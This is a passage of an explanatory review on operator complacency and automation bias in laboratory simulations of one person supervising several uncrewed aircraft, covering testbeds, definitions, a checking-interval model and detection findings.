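# Complacency in laboratory studies of one operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft

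## The operator's job and the simulators used to study it

An uncrewed aircraft (often called a drone or UAV) has no pilot on board and takes its commands from people on the ground. In supervisory control, those people set goals for the aircraft and check the automation that carries them out, rather than flying by hand. Since about 2000, researchers at MIT, at US Air Force and Navy laboratories and at several universities have put one person in charge of several simulated aircraft, made the automation go wrong, and recorded whether the person noticed. They worry about complacency, which means checking automation less than the situation warrants and so missing its errors.

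In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which a person interacts intermittently with a computer, receiving feedback from a process and sending commands to it through the computer. Because the interaction is intermittent, one operator can supervise several aircraft, attending to one when another does not need attention.

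How much of the operator's time each aircraft needs depends on which parts of the job are automated. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe the job as three nested loops. The inner loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable. The middle loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times, no-fly zones and other areas to avoid. The outer loop is the mission, where someone decides what the cameras should look at and what the pictures mean. Checking the health of engines, links and other systems runs alongside all three. This can be tedious. In the earliest set-up studied in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), the operator compared thirteen readings per aircraft with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, and flying by hand takes most of a person's attention. One person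 can therefore run several aircraft only if the automation does the flying and most of the navigating.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the human's remaining work as a cycle of five roles, also from Sheridan. The operator plans the mission, instructs the automation, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. Nearly all the experiments on complacency are about monitoring and intervening, and planning was usually complete before the participant began.

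### Why one person and several aircraft

The military is interested largely because of staffing. Large drones have needed more than one operator each; the MIT group puts a Predator's crew at two in one paper and three in another. The stated aim was to reverse that ratio, so that one operator supervises several drones. Miller, in a US Air Force thesis, describes demand for drone flights growing faster than the supply of people to operate them, and Porat and colleagues add that fewer operators mean less training and lower wage bills. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes crews who had already moved from flying to supervising, and Air Force plans that stressed minimal crew.

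Some researchers don't think the number of aircraft per operator is the right thing to focus on. Porat and colleagues first asked how many aircraft one operator could handle, but later asked how a team should divide several aircraft among its members. Still, most of the simulators reproduce the case of a single operator with a small fleet.

Delivery companies also have a financial reason to have one pilot supervise several aircraft, since a separate pilot for each would be expensive. Gunn (2026), in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*, reports that Amazon is taking its service to nearly 500 American cities. Regulation has changed more slowly. ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that does drone research for the US aviation regulator, notes that §107.35 bars one person from operating several small drones at once, and names package delivery among the uses that would benefit from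 a change. A separate proposal, Part 108, could allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, including for logistics, according to Badgi (2026) in *Beyond Line of Sight*. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the proposal was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

### Levels of automation, and one routing decision

Researchers use the term "aid" for an automated function that detects, recommends or plans on the operator's behalf. The level of automation is how much of a task the aid does before the operator has a say. Chen and colleagues reproduce the usual ten-level scale. At level 1 the operator does everything. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the computer offers a full set of options, a short list and a single suggestion, respectively. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which is called management by consent.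 At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, which is called management by exception. From level 7 up, the operator learns of actions only afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 the computer acts without involving the operator.

Suppose four aircraft are photographing a stretch of country when a new air-defence site appears on the map, with its range drawn as a ring. The ring lies across the northernmost aircraft's route, so that aircraft needs a new one. In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) told participants to accept a route suggested by the computer unless it passed through a threat ring or crossed another aircraft's route. Under that rule, the operator should reject a suggested route that avoids the ring but crosses the route of the next aircraft to the south.

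Under manual control, the system suggests no route, so the operator has to spot the ring and move the route around it on the map. Under management by consent, the system suggests a route, and the aircraft stays on its old course until the operator accepts or rejects the suggestion. Under management by exception, the system suggests the same route with a time limit, and the aircraft turns onto it when the time runs out unless the operator has vetoed it.

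Inattention therefore has different effects in the two schemes. Under consent, the aircraft keeps flying towards the air-defence site if the operator is busy elsewhere, but crosses its neighbour's path if the operator clicks "accept" without looking. Under exception, either lapse sends the aircraft along the flawed route. The computer's record also doesn't show whether the operator studied the route and wrongly approved of it or never saw it, because the operator does nothing in either case.

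Management by consent requires the operator to approve every decision, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that these approvals can overload an operator supervising several aircraft. Management by exception removes the approvals but gives the operator limited time to veto a decision. When the US Army's Patriot missile system ran in this mode during the Iraq war, its crews had about 15 seconds to veto.

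A simulator can automate different tasks to different levels. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell criticize two earlier experiments for assigning a single level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management together, which makes it hard to tell which automation helped and which hurt. In their own study, they kept the automation of flying and navigation fixed and varied only the help with the mission schedule.

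### How an aid can be wrong

Automation reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right. Experimenters set it by deciding beforehand which cases the aid will get wrong, so they know the correct answer to every case.

An aid might search aerial photographs for enemy tanks and draw a red box around each one it finds. An automation miss occurs when the aid fails to box an enemy tank that stands in the open, and an automation false alarm occurs when it boxes something else, such as a friendly tank. Both errors can occur in the same photograph.

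An operator cannot tell from the reliability figure alone whether to expect misses or false alarms. Suppose an aid is 90 per cent reliable, so that it is wrong about ten of 100 photographs, and 20 of the photographs show one enemy tank each. If all ten errors are misses, the aid finds only half the tanks, though every box it draws is correct. The operator can find the other tanks only by searching the photographs without boxes. If all ten errors are false alarms, the aid finds every tank, but a third of its 30 boxes are wrong, so the operator needs to recheck the photographs with boxes.

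Some errors fit neither description, such as when an aid recommends the wrong route or miscounts the objects in a picture. Experimenters count these errors against the aid's reliability in the same way.

### The simulators

Researchers run their experiments in simulation software called a testbed. Five testbeds recur in the studies of multi-aircraft supervision, and the operator has rather different tasks in each.

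MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment, comes from MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory. The operator supervises four aircraft on a strike against enemy air defences. Targets and routes are fixed in advance, and each target can be attacked only within a narrow time window. One screen shows the map, and a second shows the schedule, messages from the aircraft, and a chat box for commanders' questions. The operator must keep the schedule intact as threats appear and orders change, and can do so partly by requesting later attack times. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee explain that a request made 15 minutes ahead is almost certain to be approved, that one made at the last moment cannot be, and that participants knew this.

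Cummings and Mitchell used four versions of the MAUVE schedule. The simplest is a table of times. The "passive" version shows the times on a coloured timeline, and the "active" version also marks periods when several aircraft will need the operator at the same time and recommends a change. In the "super-active" version, the computer arms and fires the weapons itself, but the operator can veto each action using a box that appears up to 30 seconds beforehand. The twelve participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then flew two half-hour missions.

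MIT also built RESCHU, the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles, for surveillance and identification tasks that use a mix of vehicle types. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later version, modified at a US Navy centre, in which the operator defends an oil platform. The operator sends surface craft to identify unknown vessels, judges from a picture whether each is friend or foe, and sends underwater craft against the enemies. The aircraft fly set patterns, which the operator changes to keep them out of hazardous areas.

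Much of the work at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio has used the simulators MIIIRO (Multi-Modal Immersive Intelligent Interface for Remote Operation) and ALOA. Nelson and colleagues used a MIIIRO workstation from a laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Its left screen shows a map and its right screen shows a queue of photographs. Participants identified unknown aircraft, judged suggested re-routes, picked out enemy tanks, answered a warning light within ten seconds, and kept a mental count of symbols on the map. Twenty-four Air Force cadets did these tasks with three aircraft and again with five, in eight-minute trials. Each cadet had to get every task right in practice before starting.

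The company OR Concepts Applied developed ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy). The original ALOA report, *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), defines separate levels of automation for four tasks: dividing work among the aircraft, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. Experimenters can therefore leave one task almost manual and automate another. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe experiments that did this with two linked tasks. Whenever new photographs were needed, the operator first assigned them to aircraft and then re-routed the aircraft to take them. Each step could require more or fewer manual selections.

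The Naval Research Laboratory's task is closer to pure monitoring. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays at once. Each display's automation was right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time, and every participant worked under both high and low workload. The experimenters also tracked where participants looked.

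### A session in ALOA

In one ALOA experiment, for example, 131 undergraduates each attended a four-hour session. They filled in questionnaires about their personality and current mood, went through slides explaining the tasks, and practised until a researcher was satisfied that they could do them. Training took about an hour. Participants then supervised four aircraft in a two-hour mission without a break.

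The designers wanted the session to give the operator little to do. An average of about two events a minute required a response. They were spread over eight kinds of task, one of which the computer did on its own.

| Task | Events in two hours | Time limit | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning and re-routing aircraft | 20 of each | None | Nothing; the automation is always right |
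| Image analysis | 60 | 30 seconds | Confirms or corrects the aid's count of symbols |
| Weapon release | 60 | 20 seconds | Confirms or reverses the aid's advice on a strike |
| Unidentified aircraft | 48 | 10 seconds | Clicks a red aircraft symbol on the map |
| Digit pairs | 16 | 10 seconds | Judges whether two digits meet two criteria |
| Radio chatter | 16 | 15 seconds | Enters a colour and number on hearing the right call sign |
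| Aircraft health | 16 | 15 seconds | Clicks a yellow or red warning light |
| Chat questions | 8, among 16 irrelevant messages | None | Types an answer from the aircraft status windows |

Image analysis and weapon release had top priority and were the only tasks in which the operator had an aid to check. When an aircraft passed a target, a photograph of the target joined one of two queues at the side of the screen. The operator clicked a line in the queue to open the photograph.

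In the image analysis task, the operator counted the diamonds among 19 to 26 green shapes laid over a picture. Eight possible answers appeared below the picture, with the aid's choice highlighted, and the operator could check that choice by counting. The weapon release task was visually harder. The photograph showed two to seven tanks, friendly and hostile, which differed slightly in their proportions and in the length of the gun barrel. The aid put red boxes around the tanks it classed as hostile and recommended authorising or refusing the strike. In one sample picture, it correctly boxed two enemy tanks but also boxed two friendly tanks and left a third enemy tank unmarked.

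Both tasks used management by consent. The participant had to confirm the recommendation or choose another answer before the picture expired at the time limit.

The experimenters chose the aid's errors in advance. For 67 participants, the aid's recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time, or about 8 wrong out of 60 in each task. For the other 64, they were right 60 per cent of the time, or about 24 wrong in each task. Each participant's aid was as reliable in training as in the mission.

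For each 15-minute block, the researchers calculated how often the participant's final decision was correct, how often the participant confirmed the aid's recommendation, whether right or wrong, and how many pictures expired unopened. Each block had only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so at the higher reliability a participant would see, on average, about one planted error per task in each block.

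## What complacency means and how it can be measured

In the ALOA session, a picture might expire unopened because the participant was answering a warning light, daydreaming, or behind with the queue. A confirmed recommendation is just as ambiguous, because the aid was often right. Calling either one complacency requires a definition that excludes the other explanations. The usual starting point is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

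### Complacency, automation bias and attention

Parasuraman and Manzey found no agreed definition of complacency, but they found that most definitions share three features: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and as a result something observable goes wrong, usually a failure that the person misses or notices too late. Performance data won't show that an operator checks too rarely if the automation works perfectly. Missing a failure is also not complacency if the operator was checking as often as they should.

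Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice, or failing to act because the aid gave none, instead of using other available evidence. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Participants can make both with the ALOA tank pictures, where the other evidence is in the photograph itself. A participant commits an error of commission by authorising a strike on a friendly tank because the aid has put a red box around it, and an error of omission by overlooking a hostile tank because it has no box.

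Researchers have tended to use "complacency" when an operator monitors a process and "automation bias" when an aid contributes to a decision. Someone supervising several aircraft both monitors them and makes decisions with the help of aids, so one author might classify missing the unboxed tank as complacency and another as automation bias.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks cannot attend to all of them at once. Neglecting a manual task has immediate consequences, but neglecting an aid that nearly always works usually has none, so the operator shifts attention towards the manual work. The size of this shift depends on the person's disposition, how reliable and consistent the aid has been, and the other demands of the moment. Each uneventful period strengthens the habit, and a failure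 that the operator notices weakens it. With a decision aid, the same loss of attention can lead the operator to skip checking the aid's advice against the raw evidence, or to look at the evidence without taking it in.

On this account, complacency should appear when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and people who only have to watch the automation should catch its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that both novices and experts are susceptible and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. If they are right, experimenters cannot dismiss a poor result just because the participants were students.

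### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

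Reliability here meant the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected, so the errors that mattered were all malfunctions it missed. Reliability was constant for some participants, either high (87.5 per cent) or low (about 56 per cent), and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes under automation, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation had changing reliability. Overall, the constant-reliability group caught about a third of the failures, and the other group caught roughly four-fifths. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected the automation's failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or changing.

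The second experiment rules out the possibility that the malfunctions were just hard to see, and its result is what the attentional account predicts. Task load alone cannot explain the gap between constant and changing reliability, because both conditions involved the same manual work. However, Parasuraman and colleagues measured detection, so the claim that participants had stopped checking often enough is an inference.

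The task resembled work in a cockpit because each participant handled one simulated aircraft and did part of the flying by hand, unlike someone supervising four drones. Researchers can apply the 1993 hypothesis to multi-aircraft supervision, but they need to measure detection rates separately for it.

### How often an operator ought to check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the main objection to this line of research. They argued that a missed failure shows complacency only if the operator checked less often than an optimal observer would have. Anyone watching several things will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails, however sensibly they divide their time. To call this complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (the wording appears in *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Moray and Inagaki thought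 the fault might lie with the system's design.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the point. Suppose each check of the aid causes a loss *c*, because the operator's other work has to wait. Failures arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each causes a loss *D* for every minute it goes undetected. The operator checks every *T* minutes.

Checking costs *c*/*T* per minute. A failure is equally likely to occur at any moment between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 minutes on average before the operator finds it, and costs *DT*/2. With λ failures per minute, the total is:

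cost per minute = *c*/*T* + λ*DT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*D*/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*D*))

With *c* = 1 and *D* = 50, the table compares an aid that fails every 25 minutes on average with one that fails a hundredth as often.

| Failures per minute (λ) | Average time between failures | Best checking interval | Cost per minute if the operator checks every minute | Cost per minute if the operator checks every 10 minutes |
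|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 minutes | 1 minute | 2.00 | 10.10 |
| 0.0004 | About 42 hours | 10 minutes | 1.01 | 0.20 |

An operator who checks every ten minutes is being careless with the first aid but is checking the second at exactly the right rate. Checking the second aid every minute would look vigilant but would waste effort, at five times the necessary cost.

Suppose an experimenter plants a failure in the more reliable aid and scores it as missed unless the operator responds within a minute. An operator who checks the aid every ten minutes will respond in time only if the failure occurs in the minute before a check. The expected detection rate is therefore 10 per cent, even though the operator has not been complacent.

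The model assumes that failures arrive independently at a steady rate, that each persists until the operator finds it, and that the harm grows in proportion to the delay. It also assumes that every check takes the same effort and always reveals a failure. Many of the simulated tasks break these assumptions. An ALOA picture disappears after 20 or 30 seconds, and a collision between two aircraft does all its damage at once. Even in these tasks, judging how often someone should have looked requires knowing the failure rate, the harm a failure does, and the effort a check takes.

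The operator also has to know them. A participant who saw no failures in training has good reason to think λ is tiny, so the first failure in the mission tests a reasonable belief that the experimenter has made false. The ALOA experiment avoided this by making the aid as reliable in training as in the mission. In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the word "complacency" with two questions, whether people perceive a risk and how much of it they tolerate. In the model's terms, an operator may check too seldom because she underestimates λ, in which case better information might help, or because she knows λ but is not much bothered by *D*, in which case it would do little.

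Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied the idea of an optimal observer to data from earlier experiments. They modeled a flight simulation with one automated task and scored how efficiently each participant divided attention. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency hypothesis would suggest, but their efficiency improved over time. It should have declined if growing confidence in the automation had been making them careless, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the data.

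Their result is a serious challenge, but it depends on the model. In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In the simple model above, the best interval between checks depends on the failure rate, though only through its square root. The less reliable routine of 1993 missed three and a half times as many malfunctions as the more reliable one, so under the simple model an optimal observer would have checked it nearly twice as often. Both models set out the losses in a reasonable way but produce different standards, so a participant could meet one and fall short of the other.

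The model also shows why moderate complacency would be hard to detect. An operator who waits twice as long as the best interval incurs a total loss only 25 per cent above the minimum. Small departures from the optimum make little difference to the outcome, so an experimenter who plants only a handful of failures is unlikely to detect them.

Most experimenters have compared groups rather than calculated an optimal rate of checking. A comparison with people who do the whole task by hand sets the standard too high, because someone without an aid has to find every malfunction and should check more often. Comparing two aids on the same task, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, is fairer, but it doesn't show whether the group that caught fewer failures checked too little or the other group checked more than it needed to.

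### Reliance, compliance and the agreement rate

An operator can depend on an aid in two ways. Compliance means acting on the aid when it gives an alert or a recommendation. Reliance means assuming that all is well while the aid is silent. Yamani gives the example of a smoke detector in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. People comply with the detector when they leave the building because it sounds, and they rely on it when they stay inside because it doesn't.

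The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because false alarms and misses affect them differently. Yamani, a psychologist who works with NASA on future air transport, describes an experiment with one perfect aid and several that were 70 per cent reliable, some prone to false alarms and others to misses. False alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, while misses had the larger effect on reliance.

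*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) describes two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each participant guided one simulated drone through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Participants did worse at dealing with system failures when a low-reliability aid gave false alarms, and worse at the other tasks when it missed failures.

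Misses harm the other tasks because an operator who expects the aid to miss things has to keep checking the gauges, which leaves less time for the target search. An operator who expects false alarms can leave the gauges alone while the aid is silent, but may be slow to respond when it sounds. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent, so a single score for "dependence on automation" would combine two different habits.

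Complacency, as Parasuraman and Manzey use the term, is mainly excessive reliance, which is hard to measure because an operator who relies on the automation does nothing. Compliance is easier to measure because it involves a click that is recorded. This may be one reason studies of drone supervision often report the agreement rate, which is the share of all recommendations, right and wrong, that the operator confirms.

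A high agreement rate is not necessarily evidence of over-acceptance, which means confirming plans or recommendations that are wrong and that the operator could have recognized as wrong. For example, the more reliable ALOA aid made 60 recommendations in one task, of which 52 were right and 8 were wrong. The table shows the decisions of two imaginary operators.

| | Aid right (52 cases) | Aid wrong (8 cases) |
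|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct acceptance: operator A 52, operator B 44 | Over-acceptance: operator A 0, operator B 8 |
| **Operator rejects** | Needless rejection: operator A 0, operator B 8 | Correct rejection: operator A 8, operator B 0 |

Each operator accepts 52 of the aid's 60 recommendations, an agreement rate of 86.7 per cent. Operator A makes no mistakes, while Operator B accepts every incorrect recommendation and rejects eight correct ones.

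An agreement rate higher than the aid's reliability proves that the operator accepted some wrong recommendations. If only 52 of the 60 recommendations were right and an operator confirmed 57, at least five of the confirmed ones were wrong. The rate doesn't show whether the operator confirmed five, six, seven or all eight of the wrong ones.

Agreement rates are especially misleading when comparing aids that differ in reliability. A flawless operator would agree 60 per cent of the time with the ALOA aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, and nearly 87 per cent of the time with the more reliable aid. A reader could mistake this difference of nearly 27 percentage points for evidence that the better aid had made people less critical.

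Researchers can measure over-acceptance by the share of wrong recommendations that operators confirm, alongside the share of right ones they reject. With only eight errors per task, one decision to confirm or reject a wrong recommendation changes a participant's first share by 12.5 percentage points. In a 15-minute block with a single error, that share can only be zero or 100 per cent. Researchers can average over many participants, but they cannot say much about any individual from so few errors.

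Researchers also need to know how well people do the task unaided. A participant who studies an ALOA tank photograph carefully and still mistakes a friendly tank for a hostile one has made a perceptual error. Researchers need a group that judges the same photographs without an aid to estimate how many such errors to expect.

### The overloaded operator, the bored operator and the one who looks without seeing

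An overloaded operator misses failures because other tasks leave too little time for checking. In the model, a heavier task load raises *c*, the loss to other tasks from each check. If *c* rises from 1 to 4 with the less reliable aid, the best interval between checks doubles from one minute to two, so an operator who checks half as often is responding correctly. Complacency means checking less than the situation warrants, so this operator isn't complacent and needs fewer tasks or better displays.

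Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency when task load is high, but high task load is also the main rival explanation for missed failures. Performance on the manual tasks can help distinguish the two. It should suffer if the operator is overloaded, but hold up if attention has drifted away from a trusted aid and the operator is detecting fewer of the aid's failures for that reason. Holding task load constant and changing only the aid's history, as in 1993, is a stronger test.

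The model predicts the opposite for a bored operator, who should check often because checks take little effort away from other tasks. An operator who stops checking anyway fits the definition of complacency, but competition from manual tasks cannot be the cause, and the operator may not trust the aid at all. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, note that performance can decline after as little as 15 minutes of sustained attention. However, the people who only monitored in the second experiment of 1993 did well. The difference may lie in how demanding the displays were or how often something happened on them. The experiments with long, quiet sessions, covered later, provide more direct evidence on this.

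Personality questionnaires haven't separated boredom from complacency either. In a study described by the American research organisation MITRE (2021), 40 undergraduates completed two 40-minute sessions, a day apart, with an automated monitoring task and manual tracking and fuel tasks. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency potential did worse at monitoring. Scores on that scale correlated at 0.596 with scores on a scale of proneness to boredom, and at 0.709 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention and memory.

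The researchers took the results as evidence that people with certain personalities are more prone to complacency. But the high scorers also did worse at tracking, a task they performed by hand. If they had simply trusted the automation too much, they should have had more attention to spare for tracking. A general tendency to lose concentration would explain both results at least as well.

Another difficulty is that an operator can look at the right display and still miss the problem. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and colleagues with 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The experimenters put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the correct mode was active in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indication of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed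 to descend were surprised.

If complacency were measured by counting glances, those nine pilots would not count as complacent. They could under the attentional account, which includes people who look at information without processing it. But some of the pilots may have read the mode correctly without knowing how it affected the aircraft, and closer attention would not have helped them. Sarter and colleagues therefore also asked the pilots how each mode behaved. Few studies of drone supervision can rely on glance records alone, because an operator can likewise see a proposed route clearly and not realise that it crosses another aircraft's path.

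### What eye tracking and trust ratings can settle

Eye tracking still reflects the checking rate more closely than a detection score does, if researchers choose the right measure. Many report percent dwell time, the share of a session spent looking at a display. An operator who looks at a display for six seconds every minute has a dwell time of 10 per cent, and so does one who looks at it for a full minute and then ignores it for nine. The second operator could leave a failure unnoticed for much longer. Mumaw and Billman also describe neglect latency, the time between one look at a display and the next. It corresponds closely to the interval *T* in the model, and researchers could compare it with a calculated optimum.

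An operator who never looked at a display after it changed probably didn't know about the change, although people can pick up movement from the corner of the eye. Looking at a display is much weaker evidence that the operator knew what it showed. Pilots' minds wander while their eyes rest on an instrument, and a radio message can take their attention without moving their gaze. Expectation also affects what people notice. In a well-known experiment, nearly half of the viewers following part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman connect the same kind of blindness with the crash of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check before take-off did not reveal that the flaps were set wrongly.

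They recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, and suggest that the right control action may be the best single sign that an operator has noticed and understood a problem. Experimenters can also ask operators to talk through what they see, or briefly hide the display and ask for its last value. These questions may themselves prompt operators to monitor more than they otherwise would. This is a particular problem when measuring complacency, because participants who know a question is coming have a new reason to check the display.

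Trust ratings measure what operators believe about an aid, and these beliefs have some connection with behaviour. The review *Trust in automation* (2004) describes trust as guiding reliance, especially where a system is too complex for people to understand fully. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who rated an aid's performance higher looked at the automated task less. Ratings of how the aid worked, or of its purpose, showed no such relationship. A single general question about trust could therefore miss the part of trust that is related to how much operators look at the task.

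Trust is less closely linked to reliance than these results suggest. In the experiment that Yamani describes, trust partly explained the effect of the aid's errors on compliance, but not their effect on reliance. If this holds more widely, trust ratings are least informative about reliance, the behaviour most central to complacency.

High trust and infrequent looking together don't prove that an operator checks too little. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task and a monitoring task over three sessions, with an aid that was 70 per cent reliable. Over the sessions, participants' trust in the aid's performance rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. The researchers suggest that repeated experience can help people adjust their trust to what a system can do. The same trends could also be interpreted as the onset of complacency,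 particularly with an aid that unreliable. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would have to work out how often a participant should have looked at the aid, given the demands of the tracking task, and compare that with how often each participant did.

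## How often operators notice automation failures

If people check an aid less as it becomes more reliable, they should notice a smaller share of its errors. But a more reliable aid also makes fewer errors, so the number they miss may still fall. For example, in 100 cases, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time makes 30 errors, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time makes five. An operator who catches half the errors of either aid would miss 15 from the first and two or three from the second. Even an operator who stopped checking the second aid would miss only five.

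When an aid improves only slightly, a small drop in the operator's detection rate can cancel the benefit. An aid that is right 85 per cent of the time makes 15 errors in 100 cases, and an operator who catches 80 per cent of them misses three. If the aid improves to 95 per cent, it makes only five errors, but an operator who now catches fewer than 40 per cent of them misses more than three on average, which is worse than before. Whether a more reliable aid reduces the number of missed errors therefore depends on how steeply detection falls as reliability rises.

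### Three displays at three levels of reliability

In a 2019 Naval Research Laboratory experiment, Foroughi and colleagues compared reliability levels by having each person watch three displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. They used the Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed (SCOUT).

Participants caught about the same share of failures on all three displays, but a smaller share under high workload. They overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms. Since they could not have overlooked more than 100 per cent of the misses, they overlooked at most about 40 per cent of the false alarms.

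If operators really do detect the same share of errors at every level of reliability, they will miss a sixth as many with the 95 per cent display as with the 70 per cent display, over the same number of cases. On this evidence, making an aid more reliable is straightforwardly good.

The eye-tracking results may explain why detection varied so little. Participants spread their attention fairly equally over the three displays throughout the experiment. Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* distinguishes component-specific trust, where an operator judges each aid separately, from system-wide trust, where the operator forms one opinion of the whole set. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people default to system-wide trust when they monitor several automated displays.

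Equal attention is probably not the best policy. The worst display failed six times as often as the best, so under the square-root rule from the earlier model an optimal observer would check it more than twice as often. But participants may not have known how much the displays differed in reliability. An operator who gets no feedback learns of an aid's errors only by catching them. If she catches half, a 70 per cent reliable aid looks 85 per cent reliable to her and a 95 per cent reliable aid looks 97.5 per cent reliable, which halves the apparent gap between them. She may also look at each display in turn because that routine is easy to keep up, in which case her equal attention has little to do with trust.

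A more serious problem with using this result against the complacency hypothesis is that every participant had the 70 per cent display in view. If people do form one opinion of the whole system, that display's frequent errors would have made them warier of the other two as well, hiding the effect of reliability. Someone who supervises three displays that are each correct 95 per cent of the time might check them much less. Testing this requires separate groups, each using displays of a single reliability.

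Other experiments don't settle whether people notice more failures when automation is less reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire about complacency, cites an experiment in which they did, though they still detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study of mind wandering, participants caught a slightly smaller share of the system's errors when there were more of them. They caught 87 per cent in a condition with about 27 errors each, and 92 per cent in a condition with about five. With only five errors, however, missing one lowers a participant's score by about 20 percentage points.

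*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people used an aid almost optimally when it was barely better than guessing, and very inefficiently when it was highly reliable. Efficiency here means how close the person and the aid together came to the best performance they could have achieved. An operator can be inefficient by overruling an excellent aid too often or by following it blindly, so the result doesn't show that people trust good aids too much, which is what the complacency hypothesis predicts.

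### Feeling busy, tired or trusting

The drop in detection under high workload could reflect either overload or complacency. A more recent experiment helps somewhat to distinguish the two because it recorded how participants felt shortly before each failure. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students work as air traffic controllers in a simulator at the University of Western Australia.

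The students managed a median of eight aircraft at once over three half-hour scenarios. Thirty pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the automation missed six of these conflicts, two in each scenario. For half the students, the automation only highlighted pairs that were at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The simulation paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10.

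Both groups caught similar shares of the conflicts that the automation missed, but the students whose automation normally resolved conflicts by itself took about 12 seconds longer to step in. Students' ratings of workload, fatigue and trust predicted detection better than their group did. When a student's workload rating was one point above his own average, the odds that he caught the next missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. The odds were 1.4 times lower when his fatigue rating was one point above his average, and 1.36 times higher when his trust rating was one point above his average.

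If misplaced trust had been the main reason for missing conflicts, the last result should have been the opposite. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation can be relied on. The results fit overload better than complacency, but the experimenters did not deliberately vary workload, so something else may have changed along with the ratings. In an earlier experiment with the same self-acting automation, the group had also found that students responded more slowly after their trust rose. The 2025 experiment did not reproduce that finding, so the connection between trust and catching failures remains uncertain.

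### One miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes

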